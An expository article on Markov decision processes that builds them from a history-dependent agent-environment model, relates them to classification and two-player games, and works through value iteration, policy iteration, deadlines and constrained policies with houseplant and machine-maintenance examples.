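# Markov decision processes as models of agents: memoryless environments, history-dependent environments and classification

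## Agents, environments and traces

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of making decisions in steps. An agent sees the current state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. The MDP is the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward.

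An MDP assumes that the environment's response depends on nothing earlier than the last step. The easiest way to see how strong this assumption is is to start with a model in which the response can depend on everything that has happened so far, and then add restrictions. Limiting the dependence to the last step gives the MDP, while removing all dependence on the past gives the setting of supervised classification, the task of sorting inputs into categories.

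### The loop

When someone looks after a houseplant, the person is the agent, and the plant, with its pot, soil and windowsill, is the environment. Each morning, the agent receives an *observation* (the plant looks fresh or droopy) and then takes an *action* (water or wait). The sequence of observation-action pairs so far is the *trace*, or *history*. After two mornings, it might be (fresh, wait), (droopy, water).

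Both the environment and the agent can behave randomly. A plant left dry for a day may or may not droop, and an owner who means to water it may forget. The model represents this randomness with *probability distributions*. A probability distribution over a finite set gives each member a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. For example, "fresh 0.7, droopy 0.3" is a distribution over observations.

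The model divides time into discrete steps, which is a simplification. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledges that this looks a little unnatural for a robot interacting with a continuous world, but adds that the robot's electronics operate at discrete frequencies anyway. In the plant example, the modeller chooses one step per day, so the model omits whatever the leaves do in the afternoon unless it still shows the next morning.

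### Two functions

Two functions describe the whole arrangement. The notation here follows the doctoral thesis of Filip Cano Córdoba at Graz University of Technology. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, writes the environment's side as

$$T: (O \times A)^* \to D(O)$$

The *environment transition function* $T : (O \times A)^* \to D(O)$ takes any finite trace and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. Here $O$ is the set of possible observations, $A$ is the set of possible actions, and $O \times A$ is the set of all pairs with an observation first and an action second. The star means "any finite number of these in a row, including none", so $(O \times A)^*$ is the set of all finite traces, including the empty one. $D(O)$ is the set of all probability distributions over observations.

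The agent's side is its *policy*, its rule for choosing actions:

$$\pi: (O \times A)^* \times O \to D(A)$$

An agent π takes a trace of completed observation-action pairs and the current observation, and returns a distribution over actions. The domain of π includes the extra "$\times\, O$" because the agent acts after it observes, so the current observation has no action paired with it yet. An agent and an environment are compatible if they share the same $O$ and $A$.

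Here are some invented values of T for the plant.

| Trace so far | Fresh next | Droopy next |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| (fresh, wait) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| (fresh, water) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| (droopy, wait) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| (droopy, water) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| (fresh, wait), (fresh, water) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| (fresh, water), (fresh, water) | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The last two rows end with the same pair, a fresh plant that gets water, but the outcomes the next morning are very different because in the last row the soil was already wet from the day before. The general model allows this dependence on earlier days, but a *memoryless* environment, the kind that an MDP describes, does not.

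Both definitions allow deterministic cases. An environment is deterministic if, for every trace, T assigns probability 1 to a single observation, and a policy is deterministic if it always assigns probability 1 to one action.

### The probability of a trace

Once T and π are both known, so is the probability of every finite trace. Suppose the owner waits with probability 0.9 on seeing a fresh plant (and otherwise waters it), and waters with probability 0.95 on seeing a droopy one. How likely is the trace (fresh, wait), (droopy, water)? Four things have to happen in turn:

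- the plant is fresh on the first morning: 0.8, from the empty-trace row of the table
- the owner waits: 0.9
- the plant droops after (fresh, wait): 0.3
- the owner waters it: 0.95

Multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.2052, or about one chance in five. For a trace of $n$ steps, $o_1a_1, \ldots, o_na_n$, the same reasoning gives

$$P(o_1a_1 \ldots o_na_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} T(\tau_{i-1})(o_i) \cdot \pi(\tau_{i-1}, o_i)(a_i)$$

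where $\tau_{i-1}$ ("tau") is the trace before step $i$, so that $\tau_0$ is empty, and the large Π tells the reader to multiply the terms for every step from 1 to $n$. The double brackets look odd at first: $T(\tau)$ is a whole distribution, and $T(\tau)(o)$ is the number that this distribution gives to $o$.

The formula is the chain rule of probability. Each factor is conditional on everything before it, so the product does not assume that events are independent.

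The trace's probability is also the product of two factors, one from the environment and one from the owner. For the plant, the environment's factor is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the owner's is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. If the owner instead waits only half the time when the plant looks fresh, the environment's factor is still 0.24, but the owner's falls to 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, and the trace's probability becomes 0.24 × 0.475 = 0.114. The same description of the environment therefore works with any policy.

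Infinite traces need more care because each one can have probability zero even though one of them must occur. For example, tossing a fair coin forever must produce some infinite sequence, but each particular sequence has probability zero. Cano Córdoba and Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, both use the standard solution, which assigns probabilities to sets of infinite traces that share a finite beginning. The set of all infinite traces that start with (fresh, wait), (droopy, water) has probability 0.2052, as before, and a theorem of measure theory extends these values consistently to more complicated events. A finite trace has a positive probability exactly when the agent and environment could have produced it, but Cano Córdoba notes that this equivalence fails for infinite traces.

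### Reward, return and the discount factor

So far the owner has no reason to prefer one trace to another. A *reward* is a number that scores a single step. Let the owner get 1 for each morning on which the plant looks fresh and 0 for each on which it droops. The *return* adds up the rewards over time, with later rewards weighted by powers of a number γ ("gamma"), the *discount factor*, which lies between 0 and 1:

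$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$$

With γ = 0.9, three mornings of fresh, droopy, fresh are worth 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81.

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting rewards. First, a plain sum of rewards can grow without limit if the interaction never ends, but the return stays finite when γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded (for the plant it can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10). Second, discounting favours finishing tasks sooner. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. At γ = 0, the agent maximises only the immediate reward. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction stops at the next step.

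Leike measures how far ahead a discounting agent effectively looks by the number of steps needed to cover all but a small fraction of the total discount weight. For γ = 0.9 and a fraction of 5%, this takes 29 steps, so rewards after the first month carry less than 5% of the weight for this owner.

Because the agent and the environment both act by chance, a policy determines only the average return over all possible traces, weighted by their probabilities. This average is the *expected return*, and the usual aim is to find a policy that maximizes it. For example, in a sum over two mornings with γ = 0.9, the first morning contributes 0.8 under any policy. Under the original owner's policy, the table gives a probability of 0.691 that the plant is fresh on the second morning, so the expected return is 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.691, or about 1.42. Watering every day raises that probability to 0.84 and the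 expected return to about 1.56, so it is the better policy over two mornings. Only a longer sum would include the 0.7 chance, given in the last row of the table, of drooping on the third morning after two waterings of a fresh plant.

### What the model leaves out

T and π do not include rewards. In Cano Córdoba's general scheme, an environment consists of observations, actions and a transition function, and a reward function is an optional addition. Other writers include rewards from the start. In Leike's version, for example, the environment sends a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. Majeed presents both arrangements and regards them as equivalent under mild assumptions. A harder question is whether there is any reward whose maximisation produces the behaviour the designer wants. Majeed lists this as an explicit assumption, the "reward hypothesis".

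The model also leaves out the agent's inner workings. Cano Córdoba calls his definitions "strictly functional". An agent might be a lookup table, a machine with internal states or a person, and the model treats them all as the same agent if the same inputs always lead to the same distribution over actions. Murphy instead gives the agent an internal state, which it updates after each observation and uses to choose its action. His version is better for building an agent, since no real device can consult an ever-growing trace at every step. The functional version is simpler for studying what an environment can do to an agent, because there is less to keep track of.

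The model assumes that the agent and environment are separate and interact only through observations and actions. Leike considers this accurate for a program playing chess or Go but often false elsewhere, because a real agent is part of the world it acts on and runs on hardware that the world can damage. He keeps the assumption because the theory of decisions without it was underdeveloped when he wrote.

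The definitions also do not require the agent to know T. The plant's owner, for example, has no table of it. But this knowledge matters a good deal when looking for a good policy. Marcus Hutter (2009) points out in *Feature Reinforcement Learning* that when the environment is known, finding the agent that maximises reward is a well-defined problem and the only difficulty is the amount of computation. When the environment is unknown, it is unclear even what "maximising expected reward" should mean, because the expectation depends on the environment.

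### Classification

Supervised classification involves a set of possible inputs $X$, each usually a list of numerical features, and a set of labels $Y$. A *data distribution* over pairs $(x, y)$ describes how often each input occurs with each correct label. A *classifier* is a function $f: X \to Y$ that assigns a label to every input, and its *expected error* is the probability that $f(x)$ differs from $y$ for a new pair drawn from the data distribution. The learner receives a sample of correctly labelled inputs and tries to find a classifier with as small an expected error as possible.

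For instance, the inputs might be photographs of leaves and the labels "healthy" and "diseased". A classifier that mislabels 3 in every 100 new photographs, on average, has an expected error of 0.03. The definition does not include steps, a trace or consequences.

### Where the history-first view comes from

Hutter is the main source of the approach that starts from the full history and treats the MDP as a special case, which he set out in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). Leike and Majeed both build on it and call the setting general reinforcement learning. In his 2009 paper, Hutter describes the agent and environment as interlocking functions: the agent maps a history to an action, and the environment maps a history and an action to the next observation and reward. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), which aims to make Hutter's idealised agent AIXI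 practical, calls its history-based definition of an environment "extremely general" and notes that it covers both MDPs and partially observable MDPs, in which the agent sees the state only indirectly.

Leike has the agent move first, while Cano Córdoba, Majeed and Hutter's 2009 paper all start with an observation; Majeed considers the choice a matter of convenience. Some texts also define an environment by the probability of a whole string of percepts given a whole string of actions. This definition needs an extra rule that later actions must not affect earlier percepts, which *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the chronological condition. T satisfies this rule automatically because it never takes a later action as input.

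Cano Córdoba arrived at nearly the same model through his thesis work on *shields*, components that block or replace an agent's unsafe or unfair actions. He had been using two-player games for strict safety guarantees, MDPs for probabilistic ones, and classification for fairness. The "reactive decision-making framework" in the thesis's third chapter describes all three using the same T and π. A two-player game becomes a memoryless environment in which it matters only whether an observation is possible, not how probable it is, because the opponent may always choose the worst one. An MDP is a memoryless environment that keeps the probabilities. In classification, the inputs are the observations and the labels are the actions, and the environment draws each input from the same distribution whatever the trace. Cano Córdoba describes the chapter as original and, at the time of writing, unpublished,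 so its vocabulary is less settled than Hutter's, but the definitions are simple enough to check by hand.

This generality makes learning difficult. With two observations and two actions, there are 4 possible traces after one morning, 16 after two and more than 10¹⁸ after thirty, and T may differ for each. Because a trace always grows, the owner never meets the same one twice and cannot learn by counting what usually follows it. Hutter notes that the complete history is always enough to predict from, but that an environment that depends on all of it is "hard to impossible" to learn.

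## How memorylessness turns an environment into an MDP

The houseplant is not memoryless, because its response to water today depends on whether the owner also watered it yesterday. In a memoryless environment, only the last observation and action affect the probabilities for the next observation. Cano Córdoba writes the condition as

$$T(\tau \cdot (o,a)) = T(\tau' \cdot (o,a)) \quad \text{for all } (o,a) \in O \times A \text{ and all } \tau, \tau' \in (O \times A)^*$$

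The dot appends a pair to the end of a trace. Here τ and τ' are any two pasts, (o, a) is the latest observation and action, and the equation requires the next observation to have the same distribution in both cases. A single exception, like the one for the plant, makes the environment *history-dependent*.

### From traces to state-action pairs

Every nonempty trace has a last pair, so we can group these traces by their last pair. The plant has four groups because it has two observations and two actions. The group for (fresh, water) contains the one-step trace (fresh, water) and infinitely many longer traces that end with that pair.

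In a memoryless environment, T gives the same distribution to every trace in a group. It is therefore enough to know T for one member, and the simplest choice is the trace that consists of the last pair alone:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = T\big((s,a)\big)(s')$$

The condition then guarantees that $T(\tau \cdot (s,a))(s') = P(s' \mid s,a)$ for every past $\tau$. The *probabilistic transition function* $P$ gives the probability that $s'$ comes next, given $s$ and $a$. It takes only the pair $(s,a)$ as input, instead of the whole trace that $T$ takes. By convention, the observations of a memoryless environment are called its *states*, and the set $O$ is written $S$.

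The empty trace has no last pair, so it belongs to no group and the condition does not restrict it. T can start the environment in any way at all. Two identical machines, one new and one second-hand, may follow the same P but have very different chances of working on the first day. Anyone who wants the probability of a whole trace therefore has to supply an initial distribution ι ("iota") as well as P. The product formula for the probability of a trace becomes

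$$P(s_1a_1 \ldots s_na_n) = \iota(s_1) \cdot \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(\tau_{i-1}, s_i)(a_i) \cdot \prod_{i=1}^{n-1} P(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i)$$

The condition also implies that P cannot change over time. Since τ and τ' may differ in length, one could be empty and the other a hundred steps long, so the environment must respond to (o, a) on day 101 exactly as it would on day 1. Such an environment is *time-homogeneous*. A weaker condition that compared only traces of equal length would allow a different function $P_t$ at each step. For example, a machine whose failure rate rises every month, whatever anyone does to it, meets the weaker condition but not the full one. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from a general model whose rules can differ at every step, so it states the two requirements separately. It first assumes the *Markov property*, under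 which the reward and next state do not depend on the earlier history given the current state and action, and then assumes that the rule stays the same over time.

The condition also applies to traces that can never occur. For example, if a broken machine never recovers while someone runs it, no possible trace shows the machine broken, then run, then working. The condition still restricts T's values after such a trace, but those values never affect what happens. An environment that violates the condition only on impossible traces therefore behaves exactly like an MDP.

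### What belongs to the definition

Cano Córdoba defines an MDP as the triple $(S, A, P)$ of a set of states, a set of actions and a probabilistic transition function. Van Roy (2025) uses the same triple in *Markov Decision Processes Lecture Notes 01*. The textbook chapter *Markov Decision Process (MDP)*, from Dive into Deep Learning, adds a reward function. Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, includes rewards and an initial distribution, and gives each state its own set of available actions, which is convenient when some actions make no sense in some states. All of these definitions describe the environment's transitions in the same way.

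### How much smaller the description gets

Suppose an environment has 10 observations and 4 actions. This gives 40 observation-action pairs and 40⁵ = 102,400,000 traces of length five. A history-dependent environment may have a different distribution over the next observation for each of these traces. In a memoryless environment, 40 distributions, one for each pair, cover all of these traces and all longer ones.

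Each distribution over 10 observations takes nine numbers, since the probabilities add up to 1. P therefore takes 360 numbers, and the initial distribution takes another nine. The traces of length five alone would take 921,600,000, and those of length six would take 40 times as many.

The smaller table also makes learning possible. The plant's owner never meets the same trace twice, but an agent in this MDP keeps meeting the same 40 pairs. If it spreads its choices evenly enough to visit each pair equally often, it sees each one 100 times in 4,000 steps, and can estimate P by counting what came next. (A real policy may visit some pairs very rarely, and the estimates for those will be poor.)

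Memorylessness does nothing about the number of states, however. A state made up of 20 yes-or-no facts already has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible values.

### A machine that breaks down

Consider a machine that is either working (W) or broken (B) each morning. Its operator can run it or maintain it that day. These are invented transition probabilities:

| State and action | Working next | Broken next |
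|---|---|---|
| W, run | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| W, maintain | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B, run | 0 | 1 |
| B, maintain | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The four rows describe everything about the machine except its condition on the first morning. Trying to run a broken machine never fixes it, but a day of maintenance fixes it with probability 0.6.

Suppose the operator follows a fixed policy of running the machine when it works and maintaining it when it is broken. The operator then has no choices to make, so only the first and last rows matter. A working machine works the next day with probability 0.8, and a broken one with probability 0.6. The result is a *Markov chain*, a process without actions that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

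When the policy is itself random, each action's row counts in proportion to how often the policy picks it:

$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_{a \in A} \pi(s)(a) \cdot P(s' \mid s, a)$$

For example, if an operator tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to run or maintain a working machine, the machine has a 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.875 chance of working the next day.

Let $w$ be the long-run share of days the machine works under the original policy. Breakdowns happen on a fraction 0.2$w$ of days and repairs on a fraction 0.6(1 − $w$). Over a long period these fractions must be equal, because the machine has to be repaired before it can break down again. This gives 0.8$w$ = 0.6, so $w$ = 0.75.

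The starting state soon makes little difference. If the machine works on the first day, its chances of working on the next three days are 0.8, 0.76 and 0.752. If it starts out broken, they are 0.6, 0.72 and 0.744. In both cases, the distance from 0.75 shrinks to a fifth every day.

Some chains do not settle like this. If a machine switched between working and broken every day, the probability that it was working would never approach a fixed value, though it would work half the time on average. Neyman states the general result that, for any Markov chain with finitely many states, the average of the 1-step, 2-step, ..., n-step transition probabilities converges as n grows. The limit may depend on the starting state. If working machines never failed and broken ones never recovered, the long-run share of working days would be 1 for a machine that started out working and 0 for one that started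 out broken.

Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, had to exclude such cases to prove that the best achievable total over N steps grows in proportion to N, at the same rate from every starting state. His proof assumes that every transition has a probability above some fixed positive number, whatever the decision. He remarks that a weaker condition would do, as long as the equations describe "one interlinked system" and not two separate ones treated as one. The machine fails the strict condition because its third row contains a zero. Because of that zero, if the operator always runs the machine, it stays broken once it breaks down, which happens after five days on average from a working start. Its long-run share of working days is therefore 0.

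An operator who always maintains the machine raises the share of working days to 0.6/0.65, or about 0.92, but never runs it. That share is therefore a poor measure of how good a policy is, and a sensible comparison would need a reward for production.

The policy has to be memoryless for the states to form a Markov chain. Suppose the operator normally runs a working machine but gives it a day of maintenance if it was broken the day before. A machine that works today will then work tomorrow with probability 0.8 if it also worked yesterday, and 0.95 if it was broken yesterday. The operator's policy causes this dependence on yesterday's state, though someone who saw only the states would attribute it to the machine. The dependence disappears once the record also includes the actions.

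Cano Córdoba avoids this complication by defining policies in an MDP as functions of the current state alone. Neyman and Van Roy let a policy depend on the whole history and call it *stationary* if it depends only on the current state. Whether the agent loses anything by ignoring the history is a separate question about optimal policies.

### The past still matters

Earlier actions still matter in a memoryless environment. Suppose the machine works on Monday, and the operator will follow the original policy from Tuesday onwards. If the operator runs it on Monday, its chance of working on Wednesday is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76. If the operator maintains it on Monday, the chance is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.79.

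So Monday's decision affects Wednesday only through Tuesday's state. If the machine is working on Tuesday and the operator runs it, the chance for Wednesday is 0.8 no matter what happened on Monday. *Markov Decision Problems*, a set of lecture notes, calls the state a *sufficient statistic*, a statistical term for a summary that keeps everything in the past that helps predict the future. The notes give an example from classical mechanics, where an object's position and momentum, along with the forces on it, are enough to predict its motion without any record of how it got there.

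### Memoryless environments can be random

In a memoryless environment, the current state determines only the probabilities of what comes next. Even someone who knows the machine's state on Monday can't be sure whether it will work on Tuesday.

Van Roy's examples include both random and deterministic MDPs. In one example, the state is the number of customers in a queue, and the action is to serve them in fast or slow mode. If a new customer arrives with probability 0.3 and the fast mode finishes serving one with probability 0.6, a queue that is not empty gets shorter with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 in that mode. It gets longer with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and otherwise stays the same. In another example, the agent travels through a network of points by naming the next point. It moves there if a link exists and stays put otherwise, so every transition has probability 0 or 1.

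An environment can also be deterministic and history-dependent. In a café that gives every tenth coffee free, the observation could be whether today's coffee costs money. After a customer pays for today's coffee, whether the next one is free is determined by how many they had bought before.

Van Roy gives a second way to write an MDP that separates the rule from the randomness:

$$S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, W_{t+1})$$

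Here $f$ is a fixed function and $W_{t+1}$ is a random *disturbance*, drawn afresh at each step from a distribution that may depend only on the current state and action. For the machine, the disturbance could be a random number between 0 and 1, and the machine works tomorrow if the number is below the relevant entry in the "working next" column. But if hot weather made bad draws likely to occur several times in a row, yesterday's breakdown would be evidence about today's draw, and the two-state description would no longer be memoryless.

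### Memorylessness depends on the description

Whether an environment is Markov depends on what the modeller counts as the state. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a robot that chooses how hard to accelerate. Suppose it is 10 metres along a track and does not accelerate. It will be near 12 metres at the next step if it was at 8 one step ago, but near 9 if it was at 11. The environment is therefore history-dependent when the state is location alone, and becomes memoryless once the state also includes velocity.

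The same objection applies to the machine's two-state description. Real parts wear out, so a machine that has run for a year since its last inspection may be much more likely to fail than one inspected yesterday, even if both are working now. Bellman considered a machine that makes one item at a time and has $k$ possible sources of failure, with a chance of breaking down that depends on how many items it has made. The states "working" and "broken" are too coarse to capture this, so his state is a list of $k$ numbers, each counting the items produced since someone last examined the corresponding source of failure.

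An environment can have more than one memoryless description. Van Roy models a vehicle chasing a target that drifts at random along a line. The state can consist of the vehicle's position, its velocity and the target's position, or of just the vehicle's velocity and its distance from the target. Both descriptions are memoryless, but the shorter one doesn't show whether the vehicle has passed a particular point on the line, so it works only if the reward depends on the distance and not on the separate positions.

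For this reason, Van Roy calls an MDP a "hypothesis" about how the state evolves. Someone who writes down $S$ is claiming that nothing left out of it would improve the predictions. This claim may be false for one $S$ and true for a larger one. Gazi and colleagues point out that it is always true if the state is the entire history.

### When only possibility counts

In the two-player games that Cano Córdoba treats as memoryless environments, the opponent may pick any outcome with nonzero probability. P then reduces to a list of possible next states for each state-action pair. For the machine, the list for (B, run) contains only B, and each of the other three lists contains both W and B.

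The difference between 0.8 and 0.95 is now lost. If the operator's goal is never to see a broken machine, maintaining it is no better than running it, because the opponent can break it either way. Raising 0.95 to 0.999999 would not help, but raising it to exactly 1 would remove B from the list for (W, maintain), and an operator who began with a working machine could then keep it working forever.

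Adding probabilities distinguishes the two actions. The chance of getting through 30 days without a breakdown is about 21% with daily maintenance and about 0.1% with daily running. The game reading is right for guarantees that must hold without exception, but it is of little use when every action carries some small risk, as with most physical machines.

### Origins

An early version of the model came from game theory and included both chance and an opponent. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced games in which two players move between states. Raghavan describes each state as a small game in which one player pays the other, and the probabilities for the next state depend on the current state and both players' choices. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call Shapley's model the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley assumed that play ends with probability 1,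 a condition that *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* later dropped. Neyman notes that an MDP is a stochastic game with a single player.

Bellman's paper, dated 18 April 1957 and written at the RAND Corporation, grew out of an industrial problem about when to replace equipment. The decision at each stage is whether to keep producing, inspect the machine or replace parts, and the aim is to minimize the average cost per item.

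Ronald Howard's book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* followed in 1960. In a recollection first published in 1978, Howard (2002) traces the book to a project for the retailer Sears, Roebuck to decide which customers should receive catalogues. The model had about 50 states, with transitions every season, and the reward was the extra profit from a customer minus the cost of the catalogues. The transition probabilities came from special runs of the company's mailing system, and Howard writes that the project would not have been feasible without them.

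The best policy weighed the immediate profit from a mailing against its effect on the customer's future state. The model predicted a gain of a few percent, worth several million dollars a year. Working out this policy took so much computer time that Howard spent about six months looking for a more direct method, which became the *policy iteration* of his book. He says that he did not know of Bellman's ideas on the subject, but that his adviser may have. The book used artificial examples because the Sears work was confidential.

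## Why a memoryless environment needs only a memoryless policy

An agent in a memoryless environment can still base its decisions on the past, like the operator who gives a working machine a day of maintenance because it was broken the day before. But it doesn't need to if the MDP has finitely many states and actions and the aim is to maximise the expected discounted return over an unlimited future. Some policy that depends only on the current state then does at least as well as every policy that uses the history.

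### Replacing the history with a clock

A weaker claim is easier to prove and covers more kinds of goal. For any history-dependent policy π and fixed starting state, there is a policy π′ that uses only the current state and the time. At every step, each state-action pair has the same probability under π′ as under π. Derman and Strauch (1966) prove this by constructing π′ in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) gives a version for a random starting state, taken from Puterman's textbook on MDPs.

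Derman and Strauch call π′ "memoryless", although the way it chooses actions may depend on the day as well as the state. A strictly memoryless policy uses only the current state.

To build π′, take each day $t$ and each state $s$, and work out how often π would choose each action on that day given that the state is $s$, averaging over all the histories that could have led there. Then let π′ choose at random with those probabilities:

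$$\pi'_t(s)(a) = P_\pi(a_t = a \mid s_t = s)$$

If π can never be in $s$ on day $t$, π′ may do anything there.

Suppose the machine works on day 1. The operator runs the machine if it works and was not broken the day before, and maintains it otherwise. The machine works on day 3 with probability 0.76, the sum of 0.64 for having also worked on day 2 and 0.12 for having just been repaired. So π′ maintains a machine that works on day 3 with probability 0.12/0.76, or about 0.16, whatever happened on day 2. The same calculation for day 4 gives about 0.19, so π′ must depend on the day.

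The proof that the probabilities match goes forward one day at a time. On day 1 the state has the same distribution under both policies because nobody has acted yet. Now assume that all state-action pairs have matching probabilities on day $t$. The next state's distribution is

$$P(s_{t+1} = s') = \sum_{s, a} P(s_t = s, a_t = a) \cdot P(s' \mid s, a)$$

and everything on the right is the same for π and π′, so the left-hand side is too. By construction, π′ then chooses actions in each state as often as π does, so the pairs also match on day $t+1$. The step would fail in a history-dependent environment, where the last factor would depend on the rest of the trace.

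The expected reward on day $t$ is the sum of each pair's reward times its probability on that day. These probabilities are the same under π and π′, so the expected rewards are also the same, and the two policies have the same expected return.

Whole traces can have different probabilities under the two policies. The original operator never runs a machine on day 3 if it was broken on day 2, but under π′ this happens with probability 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.84, or about 0.10. The difference does not affect expected return, but some of the goals discussed below depend on whole traces.

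### The Bellman equation

The policy π′ may be random, it may change from day to day, and it depends on where the agent starts. None of this is necessary for maximising expected discounted return. The argument uses the *optimal value function* $V^*$, which gives the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from each state. It satisfies the *Bellman optimality equation*:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a \in A} \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s' \in S} P(s' \mid s,a) \, V^*(s') \Big]$$

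Here $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The bracket adds this reward to the discounted value of the next state, and the agent picks the action that maximises the total. As Murphy points out, the equation characterises a sum of infinitely many rewards using only one step of the environment.

Since $V^*$ appears on both sides of the equation, evaluating the right-hand side requires already knowing $V^*$. *Value iteration* therefore starts with a guess, usually 0 for every state, puts it into the right-hand side to get a new guess, and repeats.

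If two guesses differ by at most 1 in every state, their averages over tomorrow's states also differ by at most 1 for any action. After discounting, the brackets differ by at most γ, and so do the largest brackets. Each round therefore shrinks the largest gap between two guesses to at most γ times its previous size. When γ is below 1, successive guesses converge to a limit that solves the equation. There can't be a second solution, because a round would leave both solutions unchanged and yet bring them closer together. At γ = 1, convergence is no longer guaranteed, and the guesses can grow without limit.

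It remains to show that the solution, call it $V$, is the best that any policy can do. Let the agent follow any policy at all, with as much memory as it likes. Because $V(s)$ is a maximum over actions, today's expected reward plus γ times the expected value of $V$ tomorrow cannot exceed $V(s)$. Applying the same bound to tomorrow, the day after and so on gives

$$E[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1} r_n] + \gamma^n E[V(s_{n+1})] \le V(s)$$

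The last term on the left goes to zero as $n$ grows, so no policy has an expected return above $V(s)$. A policy that always takes an action that maximizes the bracket makes every inequality an equality, so it achieves $V(s)$.

That policy is deterministic and memoryless, and it is optimal from every starting state. Randomising cannot improve on it, because the average value of several actions is never larger than the value of the best one. The policy also doesn't need to track time, because with an unlimited future the agent faces the same problem from a given state on day 100 as on day 1. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (Derman, Dalal and Mannor, 2021) cites Puterman's textbook for this result too. Finiteness matters because infinitely many actions could be worth 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, in which case every action has a better one and no optimum exists.

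### Solving the machine

The operator's problem needs rewards. Suppose that running a working machine earns 10, and that a customer pays a standby fee of 8.5 for a working machine that is under maintenance. Trying to run a broken machine earns 0, and maintaining one costs 2. With the transition probabilities given earlier, solving the Bellman equation produces these totals, each of which assumes that the operator acts optimally from the next day on:

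| Discount factor | State | Run today | Maintain today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Working | **17.3** | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | Broken | 2.0 | **4.0** |
| 0.9 | Working | 77.5 | **78.1** |
| 0.9 | Broken | 56.5 | **62.8** |

The bold entries are the values of the states. A broken machine is worth repairing at both discount factors, but the best action for a working machine depends on the discount factor.

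Running the machine earns 1.5 more today but raises the chance of a breakdown by 0.15. A breakdown reduces the value from the next day onward by V(W) − V(B). Running is therefore better when 0.15 × γ × (V(W) − V(B)) is less than 1.5, which means γ × (V(W) − V(B)) is less than 10. This product is about 6.7 at γ = 0.5, so running is better, and about 13.8 at γ = 0.9, so the other action is better. The two actions tie at γ = 5/7, or about 0.71.

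Starting from zero at γ = 0.5, the first four rounds of value iteration give 10, 14, 15.7 and 16.5 for the working state and 0, 1, 2.4 and 3.2 for the broken one. The larger of the two errors falls from 17.3 to 7.3, 3.3, 1.6 and 0.8. The general bound guarantees an error below 0.1 after 8 rounds at γ = 0.5, but only after 64 at γ = 0.9, because each round may then remove only a tenth of the error.

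Howard's policy iteration takes fewer steps here. It computes the values of a fixed policy by solving linear equations, switches to any action that has a higher value given those results, and repeats until nothing changes. At γ = 0.9, an operator who starts by running working machines and repairing broken ones gets values of 73.7 for a working machine and 59.0 for a broken one. Under these values, maintaining a working machine is worth 74.1, so the operator switches to maintaining it. The next round changes nothing, so the policy is optimal.

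### Deadlines

The conclusion depends on the agent's goal as well as on the environment. Suppose the operator hands back the machine after 30 days, with γ still 0.9. The operator should repair a broken machine on any of the first 29 days but not on day 30, when the repair would cost 2 and nobody would use the result. The operator should maintain a working machine for the first 28 days and run it on the last two, when too little time remains for the lower risk of breakdown to justify maintenance.

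In a task of $H$ steps, the best action depends on the state and the current step, but not on anything that happened earlier. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, define a policy for such a task as a list of $H$ rules, one for each step. They compute the best policy backwards from the last step. The last rule maximises the immediate reward, and every earlier rule maximises the immediate reward plus the value of the next state under the rules already found. They remark that the existence of a single policy that is best from every state "may seem magical at first", but working backwards makes it fairly plain, since each rule is chosen with the later ones already fixed.

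Alternatively, the modeller can include the number of remaining days in the state. The 30-day problem then has 60 states instead of 2, and a memoryless policy is enough again.

### Constraints and coin tosses

Without the deadline, the operator maximises the long-run average reward per day. Always maintaining the machine earns about 7.69 a day, while running it when it works and repairing it when it is broken earns 7.00. Suppose a contract also requires the machine to run on at least half of all days in the long run. The first policy violates this requirement, but the second meets it because the machine runs on 75% of days.

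The operator can do better by randomising. If a working machine runs with probability 13/21 (about 0.62) and otherwise gets maintenance, it runs on exactly half of all days and the average reward is about 7.23. No deterministic memoryless policy that meets the contract achieves this average. The constraint rules out the otherwise better action, so the bound on randomising no longer applies.

An operator who keeps track of time could get the same long-run average without randomizing, by following each of the two policies in long enough blocks. Randomness can replace memory when the requirement concerns averages, but not for every rule. Some fairness quotas must hold for each finite run of decisions, and meeting them requires memory.

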